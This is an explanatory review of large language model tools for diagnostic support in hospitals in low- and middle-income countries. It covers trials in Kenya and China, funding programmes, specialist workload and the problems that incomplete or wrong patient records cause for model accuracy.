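# Large language models for diagnostic support in hospitals in low- and middle-income countries: safety, patient records and limited resources

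## What these tools are and the hospitals they would enter

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, and often images, that produces text in reply to a request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Given a patient's notes and test results, an LLM can produce a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the illness, usually in order of likelihood. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient during care. It existed for decades before LLMs, but it can now work from ordinary written notes, and companies and foundations are now paying to bring it to countries the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income (LMICs), where doctors are few.

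Two large studies of such a tool with real patients took place in the same private network of outpatient clinics in Kenya. Public hospitals usually have sicker patients, less complete records and fewer computers, so the results may not apply to their wards.

### From the typed note to the screen

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describe AI Consult, a tool that runs in the clinics of Penda Health, a private network in Nairobi. They give enough detail to follow a single request from start to finish.

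Say a mother brings in a three-year-old with a fever. A clinical officer sees them. In Kenya and several other countries, clinical officers are clinicians with a three-year diploma who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians. The officer types the complaint, temperature and history into the electronic medical record (EMR), the computer system that holds the clinic's notes, orders and results. When the officer moves out of a key field, the EMR automatically gathers everything typed so far about the visit, leaves out the name, contact details and national identification number, and sends the rest for advice to the model, which at Penda was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

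The model receives the patient's details along with a long, fixed set of instructions. These set out the model's role, summarise the relevant guidelines, describe Penda's circumstances, define how serious a problem must be to trigger an alert, and give sample answers.

The model breaks all this text into short pieces called tokens. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. None of these steps looks up a fact in a medical database. Any medical knowledge the model has is stored in numerical settings fixed during training. This is why one model can comment on both malaria and a broken wrist, and also why it can produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is invented or unsupported by the notes. Penda used a low "temperature" of 0.1, which makes the model nearly always pick the most probable token, and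 capped replies at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

The reply gives a colour, the reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. If the child's record has no vital signs, the reply should be red, because Penda's staff included missing vital signs in the sample red answers. The officer can then follow the advice, change it or disregard it.

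Small choices in this chain mattered a good deal. Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but Korom and colleagues report that by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Penda also chose speed over the deeper analysis of slower "reasoning" models. Much stronger models than GPT-4o now exist, and the design lets a clinic switch to one. But any model would still have only what somebody typed, so if nobody recorded the child's stiff neck, the advice would not take it into account.

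### A chatbot, a background checker and a second reader

With a chatbot, the clinician types a question and gets an answer. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes SMARThealth GPT, a Hindi and Telugu chatbot meant to answer questions about pregnancy care from India's community health workers. Penda's 2024 version also worked on request. Clinicians clicked a button in the EMR and chose which part of the visit they wanted feedback on. They used it in about 60% of visits, and often did not act on correct feedback. A chatbot is cheap to introduce because it needs no connection to the hospital's records, but a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to consult it.

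A background checker, such as the later AI Consult, checks every visit without waiting for a question, but it can interrupt clinicians. In early testing, gaps in the written history set off so many red alerts that Penda had to relax the threshold. A checker also needs clinicians to type into an EMR while the patient is still in the room, so a hospital where doctors write on paper and a clerk enters the notes later can't use one in this way.

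The remaining form is a second reader of a whole admission. The model receives the admission note, ward-round entries, laboratory results and scan reports, and produces a differential diagnosis. The team compares this with the ward diagnosis, which is the one they recorded themselves. This form is the closest to hospital work and the furthest from what Penda studied. The median consultation in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues lasted 11 minutes, which makes for a short record, whereas ten days on a ward produce a long one with copied passages and contradictory entries. However, a second reader could run overnight, so a hospital could choose a slower and stronger model.

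### Why older decision support had limited effect

The older kind of software follows rules that people write by hand, such as "if a child has a fever and is breathing fast, assess for pneumonia." *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS) on Clinical Outcomes* (Jain, Bodade and Pati, 2025) traces this approach back to MYCIN, an early program that helped to diagnose bacterial infections and suggested treatments. Anyone can inspect the rules, and the same entries always give the same advice. But a rule works only on the fields its author planned for, and the software gives no advice on cases that no rule covers.

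Each form of LLM tool partly loosens that constraint. Clinicians can question a chatbot in their own words instead of following a decision tree's fixed series of choices. A background checker can work on free text, while a rule-based reminder needs ticked boxes and coded entries. To handle a whole admission, a rule-based program would need someone to code every relevant finding first, and few busy wards have anyone to do it.

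Rule-based tools have had some success. Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its EMR in 2019 and 2020, and within 12 months adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Other quality work ran at the same time, so the rise can't be credited to the trees alone. Korom and colleagues add that large gaps remained in history-taking, diagnosis and management, because the trees covered few of the situations a clinician meets in a day.

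Agweyu and colleagues blame the older tools' limited success in LMICs on rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with the way clinicians work. That is plausible, but the only work they cite for it is a study of LLMs, so it is better read as the judgement of experienced people than as a measured result. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes modest average gains, often with extra friction. Jain and colleagues point to more basic obstacles, including weak infrastructure and a lack of money and technical staff. They also note that developers designed most systems for well-equipped hospitals, whose tests and guidelines may differ from local ones. Their paper is a plan for a systematic review and has no results yet, so it is still unclear how much effect the older tools have in LMICs.

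LLMs address only some of these problems. They accept free text and cover far more conditions, but they don't help with power cuts or missing computers. Their training data also come largely from high-income countries, which brings back the problem of tools designed for other settings. Brey and colleagues favour a hybrid that uses an LLM to handle the language on top of explicit rules from clinical guidelines.

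### The hospital and its patients

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That is roughly one physician for every 3,300 people, against one for about every 260.

In a public hospital, a clinical officer, nurse or junior doctor often records the first diagnosis. A specialist may see the patient days later or not at all. Basic blood tests, malaria tests and X-rays are commonly available on site. CT scans, blood cultures and tissue pathology often are not, or they depend on a machine that works only some of the time and a fee the family may not be able to pay. Without those tests, many diagnoses rest on the history and examination and remain unconfirmed.

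Patient numbers vary widely. Brey and colleagues write that a rural primary care nurse might treat more than 70 patients a day, which leaves less than seven minutes for each over eight hours. A hospital's outpatient department may come close to that number, while the load on a ward depends on its beds and staffing. A hospital should count its own patients before choosing a tool, because a tool that adds one minute per patient would take more than an hour a day at 70 patients.

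Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Brey and colleagues link 8.6 million deaths a year across 137 of these countries to inadequate access to good care. Together, the two figures suggest that about 5 million people a year die after reaching care. These deaths are the strongest reason to consider diagnostic support, but it could not prevent all of them. Poor care also includes late referral and a lack of drugs, oxygen or blood for transfusion, which better diagnostic advice would not fix.

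A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong, missing or later than it should have been, given the information that the clinician had or could have obtained. To count errors in the Penda study, physicians read the notes of each visit and marked faults from a list: a main diagnosis that was missing, probably incorrect or more specific than the notes could support, or a further diagnosis that was absent or probably wrong. They judged the main diagnosis probably incorrect in 26.5% of visits without AI Consult. Agreement between two physicians on whether a diagnostic error was present was low, at 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Error rates of this kind depend on physicians' opinions of the notes, and a hospital that wants to measure its own errors will have the same difficulty.

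Studies in this field often report odds ratios and 95% confidence intervals. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A value of 1 means no difference. In the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, which means the odds were an estimated 23% lower with the tool. A 95% confidence interval is a range around such an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The interval in the Kenyan trial ran from 0.55 to 1.08, and because it includes 1, the result is compatible with the tool having made no difference.

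### Who is paying in 2026

Much of the push to introduce these tools comes from outside the hospitals. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) and Gates's *Expanding access to health care through AI* (2026) both describe a joint programme that starts in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are committing $50 million, or $50,000 per clinic, part of it as technology and technical support instead of cash. Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* reports that Rwanda also wants decision support for its more than 60,000 community health workers.

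The argument for starting there is based on staffing, but the published accounts are hard to reconcile. Gates writes that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends about four, and that closing the gap would take 180 years at the current pace. Health Policy Watch reports that Rwanda set out to quadruple its health workforce in four years and has almost done so.

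In September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a far larger sum, at least $1 billion for AI over two years. About 40% is for health, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). That would be about $400 million, but it has to cover drug and vaccine discovery and maternal care tools as well as decision support for frontline staff. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, observes that the foundation focuses more on spreading the technology's benefits than on safeguards. However, the foundation's *AI for Equity* page lists a joint effort with Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to fund locally led evaluations of AI health tools.

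This money arrives during a decline in development assistance for health, which fell by just under 27% in 2025, according to a Gates Foundation estimate reported in Reuters' *Gates Foundation and OpenAI's $50mln push for AI health in Africa*. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, says in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut.

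Neither announcement sets aside money for hospital wards, so a public hospital should not assume that these programmes will pay for its tool. The organisations paying for deployment also helped to pay for the evidence. The Gates Foundation funded the Kenyan trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance, although Agweyu and colleagues state that neither had any role in the trial's design or analysis. The earlier Penda study was less independent of the supplier, since several of its authors worked at OpenAI.

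## Choosing a diagnostic task where specialists are scarce

A hospital that has to pay for a tool itself will probably start with one task. The same model can be useful at one point in a patient's stay and dangerous at another, because the user, the information and the consequences of a mistake change.

### From the front door to discharge

At triage, a nurse decides who needs a clinician first, often within a minute or two. By then the nurse knows the patient's age and complaint and, if the equipment works, the vital signs. If the tool ranks a child with meningitis as routine, the child may wait for hours. If it ranks too many people as urgent, the urgent queue becomes as slow as the ordinary one.

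Some hospitals may want patients to use the tool themselves while they wait. LLMs score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but this does not necessarily carry over to real use, so *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested models with 1,298 members of the public. A patient may not know which details matter, so good results with clinicians do not show that the tool works for patients who use it alone.

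By the time a patient is admitted, a clinical officer or junior doctor has taken a history and done an examination, and a few blood results may be back. Clinicians commonly leave out a possible diagnosis at this stage. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 outpatient records from Penda. In 230 of them (about 16%), the clinician's first notes omitted a critical alternative diagnosis. An LLM's differential could fill such gaps, but a wrong one could determine treatment for days, because ward staff often copy the admission diagnosis forward.

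The same review found potentially harmful advice in 115 of the model's responses (7.8%). Of these, 54 recommended an unsuitable drug, 37 left out a critical diagnosis and 17 gave an incorrect one. A hospital that asks only for a differential diagnosis, with no treatment plan, would avoid the most common type of harmful advice.

On the ward round, the team has more test results and knows whether the patient is improving on treatment. The user is whoever leads the round, on many days a junior doctor. A wrong suggestion often results only in an extra test, but it can also lead the team to stop a treatment that is working.

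The same doctor usually decides whether to refer a patient, and by then has most of the information the hospital can produce. An unnecessary transfer can use up a family's savings and fill a bed that someone else needed, but a patient who needs a transfer and doesn't get one can die. Brey and colleagues warn in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* that AI might improve test scores and still increase inappropriate referrals.

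At discharge, a doctor or nurse could use the tool to check for unresolved problems, such as an abnormal result that no diagnosis explains. Agweyu and colleagues' safety review describes an outpatient visit in which the clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. The model pointed out anaemia in her blood count, and the clinician added it to her diagnoses. A false alarm at discharge takes a few minutes to check, but false reassurance is hard to correct because the patient may not see a clinician again.

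For most hospitals with few specialists, the first ward round after admission looks like the best place to start using a language model, because the first test results are back and there is still time to change treatment. Triage looks like the worst, because the least information is available and the nurse has the least time to question the model's answer. These judgements are based on how wards work, and no trial has yet confirmed them.

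### A chatbot that prepares patients for the specialist

The most direct trial evidence on saving specialists' time comes from outpatients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA at two university hospitals in western China, in a health system where many patients see specialists without a referral. PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The patient answers its questions on a phone by voice or text, usually in about nine exchanges. PreA then writes a report, which the specialist reads just before the consultation. The report contains the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

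The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people to use PreA alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or to see the specialist as usual. They analysed data from 2,069 participants, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. About a fifth were relatives or other carers, and 37% of participants earned less than 2,000 yuan a month. All participants had to be able to communicate by mobile phone.

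Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes with usual care, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). Specialists spent slightly longer reading beforehand, so their net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up. Help from an assistant made no significant difference.

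Specialists also rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, against 1.73 with usual care. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99, against 3.44. In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) points out that the usual-care report held only the patient's age and sex, so almost any fuller report would have scored better. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot. Basu considers the shorter consultation the most robust of the three main results.

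Tao and colleagues did not test PreA's diagnoses against a reference standard, an answer that experts treat as correct. The diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of the cases they compared, and in most of the others the specialist had recorded no diagnosis. But the specialists had read PreA's report first, so their agreement is weak evidence that PreA was right. A computer program could barely distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not, which the researchers take as a sign that specialists did not simply adopt its advice. Basu notes that a record of which suggestions doctors accepted would be stronger evidence. The trial did not measure repeat visits or adverse events, so it is unclear whether a three-minute consultation is as safe as a four-minute one.

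Before the trial, the researchers also trained a version of PreA on recorded consultations from local clinics. With 300 simulated patients, that version failed to give a needed diagnosis in 30% of cases and to suggest needed tests in 39%. It had apparently learned the shortcuts of rushed consultations, so training a model on a hospital's past practice may not improve the model.

These crowded hospitals probably resemble a public outpatient department more than Penda's clinics do. The results support using a chatbot to take a history before a specialist visit, but they don't extend to inpatients, many of whom are too ill to use a phone.

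### Advice that someone can act on

If a model recommends a CT scan and the nearest scanner is four hours away, the advice may be useless. It may also do harm if the family borrows money for the journey or the team delays treatment while waiting for the scan. Brey and colleagues argue that prediction tools which do not support action only add to the workload.

In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, one Penda clinician said that AI Consult was generally accurate but sometimes recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya, or tests that clinics at that level rarely did. Agweyu and colleagues found this problem to be rare in their safety review. In 1,153 of the 1,469 records, nothing in the notes required the model to adapt its advice. The model adapted fully in 309 of the other 316 and fell short in 7. However, notes rarely record that a pharmacy has run out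 of a drug, so the reviewers could have missed some unsuitable suggestions.

The usual remedy is to add a list of what the hospital has to the fixed instructions that the model receives with every patient. Here is how part of it might look for an invented district hospital:

| Part of the instructions | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Available at all hours | Malaria rapid test, haemoglobin, glucose, urine dipstick |
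| Available on weekdays, 8:00 to 16:00 | Full blood count, creatinine, chest X-ray |
| Available only by transfer | CT scan, 90 km away; the family pays for the scan and transport |
| Not available | Blood culture, MRI |
| Out of stock on 3 March | Ceftriaxone |
| Rule for the model | List every likely diagnosis, including those we cannot confirm here. Recommend only tests and drugs we have. If the best test needs a transfer, state what to do in the meantime and which findings would justify the journey. |

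The first sentence of the rule is there for safety, because a model told there is no CT scanner might otherwise drop bleeding in the brain from its differential, when the team needs to consider it even more carefully without a scan. Penda similarly instructs the model not to mark a test as missing if only a higher-level facility would normally do it, and to suggest referral where the test is important.

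Someone has to keep the list of available drugs and tests up to date. A pharmacist could update the drugs each morning and the laboratory could report broken machines, because an out-of-date list leads the model to confidently recommend drugs or tests that are unavailable. The model may also ignore an instruction to keep to the list, so the hospital should try it on cases where the obvious test or drug is unavailable.

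A more ambitious approach is to have software choose the next test. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) describes ACTMED, which uses an LLM to help estimate how much each possible test would clarify the diagnosis, and then picks the most useful one. If a patient might have either tuberculosis or bacterial pneumonia, for example, a test that often gives the same result for both does little to distinguish them. A hospital could limit the choice to tests on its own list. The researchers evaluated ACTMED on existing datasets, so its effect on patients is unknown.

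### Can one specialist review the flags?

Suppose that a hospital admits 100 patients a day and its staff miss a serious diagnosis in 5 of them. A tool flags 80% of those 5 patients and, wrongly, 10% of the other 95. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any tool of this kind:

- True flags: 0.80 × 5 = 4 a day
- False flags: 0.10 × 95 = 9.5 a day

The specialist therefore has 13.5 flags to review each day, of which about 30% are correct, and the tool misses one patient. This is much better than checking at random, since 13.5 randomly chosen admissions would contain only about 0.7 missed diagnoses.

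At 15 minutes each, the reviews take almost three and a half hours a day. One specialist could do that only if they had few other duties. Patients also arrive at weekends, so a specialist who works five days a week would face about 19 flags per working day, or 4.7 hours of review. If the specialist visits once a week, about 95 flags will be waiting, many of them too old to help the patient.

The workload changes a good deal with the assumptions:

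| Invented scenario, per 100 admissions | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Review time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 missed diagnoses, 10% false-flag rate | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 3.4 hours |
| 5 missed diagnoses, 5% false-flag rate | 4 | 4.75 | 46% | 2.2 hours |
| 5 missed diagnoses, 20% false-flag rate | 4 | 19 | 17% | 5.8 hours |
| 2 missed diagnoses, 10% false-flag rate | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% | 2.9 hours |

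The last row matters for hospitals whose staff already diagnose well. The specialist works almost as long as in the first row but finds fewer than half as many missed diagnoses.

The hospital also has to be able to act on a true flag. If it can treat the condition in only two of the four patients, the specialist carries out almost seven reviews for each patient who could benefit. Narrowing the task to a few dangerous conditions that the hospital can treat, such as meningitis and ectopic pregnancy, can reduce the specialist's workload.

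Another option is to send the specialist only the cases where the model is least reliable. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) proposes this for choosing epilepsy drugs. Its method estimates how uncertain the model is by combining the answers the model gives under several versions of its instructions. This could shorten the specialist's queue, but if the model makes the same mistake under every version, the case may never reach the specialist.

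### Spending the same money on something else

Agweyu and colleagues put the model's cost in the Kenyan trial at $0.04 per patient, or $4 a day for 100 patients. Ward records are longer, so they would probably cost more to process, and the figure leaves out computers, connections and staff. In the example above, the specialist's time would probably cost far more than the model.

The Kenyan and Chinese trials both compared a tool with usual care, so they cannot show whether the money would do more good if spent on something else. The evidence on the alternatives is indirect.

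Telemedicine lets a remote specialist question the ward team and look at the patient on a screen. It suits hospitals with no specialist on site, but every call uses the time of a specialist elsewhere. Brey and colleagues rank AI with telemedicine as cheaper per visit than AI with a generalist doctor, but more expensive than AI with a frontline clinician. Their ranking is a diagram without prices, so a hospital would need local quotes. A hospital can also combine telemedicine with the AI tool, using the tool to select patients to discuss on a daily call.

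More laboratory tests would provide new information, whereas an LLM can only reinterpret what is already in the record. At Penda, where clinics have laboratories on site, physicians judged that key tests were missing in 36.5% of visits without AI Consult and 32.9% of visits with it, a relative reduction of only about a tenth. Extra tests may not be used well either. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* cites an estimate that 40% to 60% of diagnostic tests are unnecessary, though that figure may not apply to a hospital that lacks basic tests.

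Hiring another doctor is the strongest option where the hospital can recruit one, because a doctor can examine patients, perform procedures and act on what they find. Hospitals often can't, and Brey and colleagues cite a projected global shortage of about 10 million health workers by 2030. In the Chinese trial, specialists who took part saw 28.5 patients per shift, while matched colleagues outside the trial saw 24.8. If PreA caused the whole difference, six or seven specialists using it would together see about as many extra patients as one additional specialist. But Tao and colleagues did not assign specialists to the two groups at random, so those who took part may have been faster anyway.

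A hospital can learn more from its own records than from these comparisons. It could review its last 30 deaths or serious delays and ask what was missing in each. If nobody had thought of the right diagnosis, a language model might have helped. If the team suspected the diagnosis but could not confirm it, the hospital needs tests or faster referral. If the diagnosis was right but treatment came too late, the hospital needs staff, drugs or oxygen.

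## Checking and repairing incomplete patient records

A hospital that reviews its last 30 deaths will probably find that some of the files are lost, illegible or missing important information. A diagnostic tool would have to work from the same files, so the hospital should find out what is missing from its records, and why, before it tests any model.

### One patient, several records

A hypothetical 35-year-old woman comes into hospital with a cough and weight loss. A clinical officer writes her admission note on paper. Her blood count is in the laboratory's register, and her chest X-ray is in an envelope with no written report. The HIV clinic across the yard tested her two years ago but keeps the result in its own computer system under a different patient number. The file from her last admission is in a storeroom under a third number, and nobody on the ward has asked for it.

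*Missed opportunities for digital health data use in healthcare decision-making* (Chepkirui, Dellicour and colleagues, 2025) describes fragmented patient records in Homa Bay, a Kenyan county on Lake Victoria. The study surveyed 112 health facilities in 2022 and 2023, and 93% had an electronic medical record (EMR) system. But nearly all of these facilities had the national HIV system, which staff used almost exclusively for patients with HIV. The county referral hospital used seven systems. The HIV systems shared data with one another but not with the systems for other patients. In 97% of facilities, staff gave each new patient a record number by hand, and one patient could have separate numbers for outpatient, inpatient and antenatal care.

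A high coverage figure can therefore include hospitals whose medical wards may not use electronic records. In Uganda, the national EMR runs in more than 360 facilities, but mainly in their HIV clinics, according to *Pharmacovigilance for Vaccines Used in Pregnancy*. For the Pacific islands in 2024, *National Electronic Health Record Coverage in Pacific Island Countries and Territories* reports electronic records in 19 of 41 tertiary facilities, but in only 108 of 4,276 facilities overall (2.5%). *Perception and barriers to electronic medical record use among physicians and nurses* cites coverage estimates of 18% to 23% for hospitals in Nigeria and, depending on the level of care, 24% to 46% for health facilities in Kenya.

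Some governments are trying to connect separate health record systems. Nyandoro (2026), in *Zimbabwe digitises health data*, reports that Zimbabwe has connected 13 systems to one national platform. The Citizen's *Government connects 222 public health facilities to digital records system* describes a Tanzanian platform for exchanging patient information, and Mashilo (2026), in *Gauteng health digitises patient records at 23 hospitals*, reports on digitisation in one South African province. A hospital in such a programme should check whether ward doctors can open an individual patient's results, because some national platforms only collect totals for reporting. A "digitised" record may also be an image of a page that software can't search.

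Notes that reach the model may still be hard to interpret because of their abbreviations. Clinicians in some African hospitals write "RVD", for retroviral disease, when they mean HIV, and "PTB" can stand for pulmonary tuberculosis or preterm birth. Clinicians in Kenya have reported that a tool misread their acronyms. Adding a one-page list of the hospital's own abbreviations to the model's fixed instructions would reduce this risk.

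Paper records have gaps too. Mlonyeni, Khosa and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness of Paper-Based Clinical Records as a Dimension of Clinical Record Quality*, checked 255 randomly chosen paper records from four public hospitals in South Africa. On average, the records contained 90% of the applicable clinical care items. But only 56% documented the assessments staff had carried out, 60% had the patient's name on every page and 23% had an identifiable signature. A loose page without a name can end up in another patient's file, and without an identifiable signature, staff cannot tell whom to ask about a doubtful entry.

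Records in ordinary use are probably worse than Mlonyeni and colleagues found, because they left out files that were unavailable or too damaged or illegible to assess, and they checked whether an entry was present, not whether it was correct. Their overall completeness score of 54.5% is also a poor measure of how useful the records are for diagnosis, because it gives consent forms as much weight as clinical care.

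### Four faults and what the model receives

The invented patient's HIV status could be missing or misleading for four reasons, and each needs a different repair.

| Fault | What happened | What the model receives | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked for | Nobody offered her a test | Nothing | A question, then a test |
| Asked but not written down | She told a nurse, who was called away before noting it | Nothing | Asking her or the nurse again |
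| Written but not reachable | The result is in the HIV clinic's system | Nothing | A person or a data link that can fetch it |
| Wrong | The note gives another patient's negative result | A false fact | A check against a second source |

The model receives the same blank whether nobody asked the question, nobody wrote down the answer, or the answer is in another building. Busy clinicians often write down only what they find, so the model also can't distinguish a symptom the patient doesn't have from one nobody asked about. Checking for blanks won't catch wrong entries.

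According to PATH, the recommendations of the model used at Penda agreed with clinicians' decisions and national guidelines in 89% of routine cases and 76% of complex ones, and incomplete data entry explained most of the disagreements. Public wards probably lose more information, because patients stay longer and more of the records are on paper.

Some invented numbers show what one blank can do. Suppose that 30% of inpatients with a cough and weight loss have HIV. Of those with HIV, 40% have tuberculosis, and of those without it, 10% do. If nobody has recorded a patient's HIV status, the best estimate of the probability of tuberculosis is the weighted average:

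0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 12% + 7% = 19%

The 19% estimate is correct on average, but it is less than half the true probability for a patient with HIV (40%) and almost double that for a patient without it (10%). Suppose the hospital has few tuberculosis tests and saves them for patients whose probability is above 30%. Among 100 patients with unrecorded HIV status, it would test nobody and miss all 19 cases. A better model can't fix this, because the missing information is the patients' HIV status. If the hospital tested them for HIV first, it would then give tuberculosis tests to the 30 patients with HIV, who include 12 of the 19 cases.

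Even the 19% estimate assumes that patients with no recorded HIV status are typical. Where the HIV clinic keeps separate records, the patients whose status is missing from the ward notes may include many whom the clinic already treats. If half of the patients with a missing status had HIV, the best estimate would be 25%, but a model that read the blank as "negative" would estimate 10%.

### Hiding one kind of information at a time

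In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when part of a case is missing. They took 469 written cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz and two other test sets, MediQ and MedQA, and sorted the facts in each case into symptoms, past medical history, social history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. Then they hid one category at a time and asked Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, for a diagnosis.

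Hiding the laboratory results lowered accuracy the most, by 19.8 percentage points, followed by imaging (16.6), symptoms (7.2) and the physical examination (7.1). The history and examination still matter in hospitals, because test cases often put the decisive clue in a test result, whereas a district hospital with few tests depends much more on what the patient says and what the clinician finds.

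The researchers then added a questioning step before the model's answer, using a program also called MedClarify. The model lists possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, and writes questions that could confirm or exclude them. The program estimates how much the answer to each question would reduce the uncertainty, measured with a form of entropy. In standard entropy, two diagnoses at 50% each have 1 bit, and two at 90% and 10% have about 0.47 bits. MedClarify adjusts this so that closely related diseases, such as two types of pneumonia, add less uncertainty than unrelated ones. It selects the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most, updates the scores using the answer, and repeats.

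On the 170 journal cases, this questioning regained 11.5 points when laboratory results were hidden and 23.7 points when imaging was hidden. When the model chose its questions without the program's help, it regained only 1.7 and 0.9 points, respectively. These gains can't be subtracted from the losses above, which are averages over all three test sets.

Questioning had a larger effect when Wong and colleagues hid all six categories together:

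| Percentage of cases with the correct first diagnosis | Journal quiz | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete case | 36.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| All six categories hidden, no questions | 8.7 | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| Hidden, then the model's own questions | 28.0 | 41.2 | 44.3 |
| Hidden, then MedClarify's questions | 36.1 | 46.1 | 48.4 |

On average, hiding everything lowered scores by 29 points, and MedClarify recovered 27 of them. Letting the model ask its own questions recovered 21, so most of the benefit came from asking questions at all. MedClarify may also help less with a stronger model. On MediQ, compared with letting each model ask its own questions, it added 4.9 points for Llama but only 2.3 for GPT-5.1.

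These results are probably too optimistic for a ward, because a second AI model simulated the patient, gave clear answers and could draw on the case's clinical records. One MedClarify example includes a question about whether anyone has done a particular blood test, followed by a request for the result. If nobody had done the test, the result would still be missing after the question. The gains therefore apply best to facts that someone at the bedside knows or can look up. MedClarify also used about nine questions per case, which would add three minutes per patient at 20 seconds each.

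### Wrong facts do more damage than missing ones

Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, compared the effects of false and missing information. Five models interviewed simulated patients in 85 cases. Some patients cooperated, while others were scripted to withhold facts, contradict themselves or invent symptoms. Withheld facts lowered the models' accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, and occasional contradictions lowered it by about 3. Invented symptoms lowered it by 22 points on average, ranging from 19 to 31 across models.

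Models that asked more questions recovered some of the withheld facts, but the extra questions did not make up for invented facts. When patients invented symptoms, the models still collected almost as much true information as usual, so an audit that only counts missing items would rate such a record as nearly complete.

The scripts were more misleading than ordinary mistakes in a file. A patient with harmless positional vertigo might report slurred speech, which suggests a stroke, whereas a copying error often doesn't suggest any specific diagnosis. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to repair records by guesswork. If software joins two different patients' files because their names and ages match, it replaces missing information with false information. A hospital should require a match on at least three details, such as full name, date of birth and village, and have a clinician confirm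 the match with the patient.

Experienced clinicians also know which parts of a file to distrust, but that knowledge is hard to pass on to a model. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked with cancer researchers in the United States who wanted an LLM to extract facts from patients' notes. The clinicians knew where to look and how to judge what they found, but in 12 of 14 tasks they had difficulty getting the model to do the same. Labelling every item with its source and date is a modest first step. An entry such as "HIV negative, laboratory, 3 March 2026" gives the model and the clinician more information for judging the result than "HIV negative" alone.

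### Why a fluent answer can hide the gaps

The published cases in an LLM's training data usually contain everything needed for the diagnosis, followed by the diagnosis itself, so the model is likely to produce a confident diagnosis even from an incomplete record. The answer will cite the recorded facts and give sensible reasons. Unless the model has been told to list missing information, its answer may give no sign that a field such as HIV status was blank. A false entry will also look as convincing in the explanation as a true one.

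*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases in three rounds. The models had to request each piece of information, and they obtained about 57% of what was available in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained genetic results that affect treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to score higher, and the best model scored 68% overall.

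The researchers graded the written reasoning of 17 models on a scale designed for clinical reasoning, and 91% of the answers nevertheless reached the threshold for high quality. Invented facts were rare, so a search for hallucinations would have found few problems. Models with higher reasoning scores also tended to be more accurate, so the explanations are still worth reading, but a good explanation does not show that the model had enough information.

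Models also fill blanks with guesses. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with clinical scores, where it is possible to work out exactly when a missing item matters. One score estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

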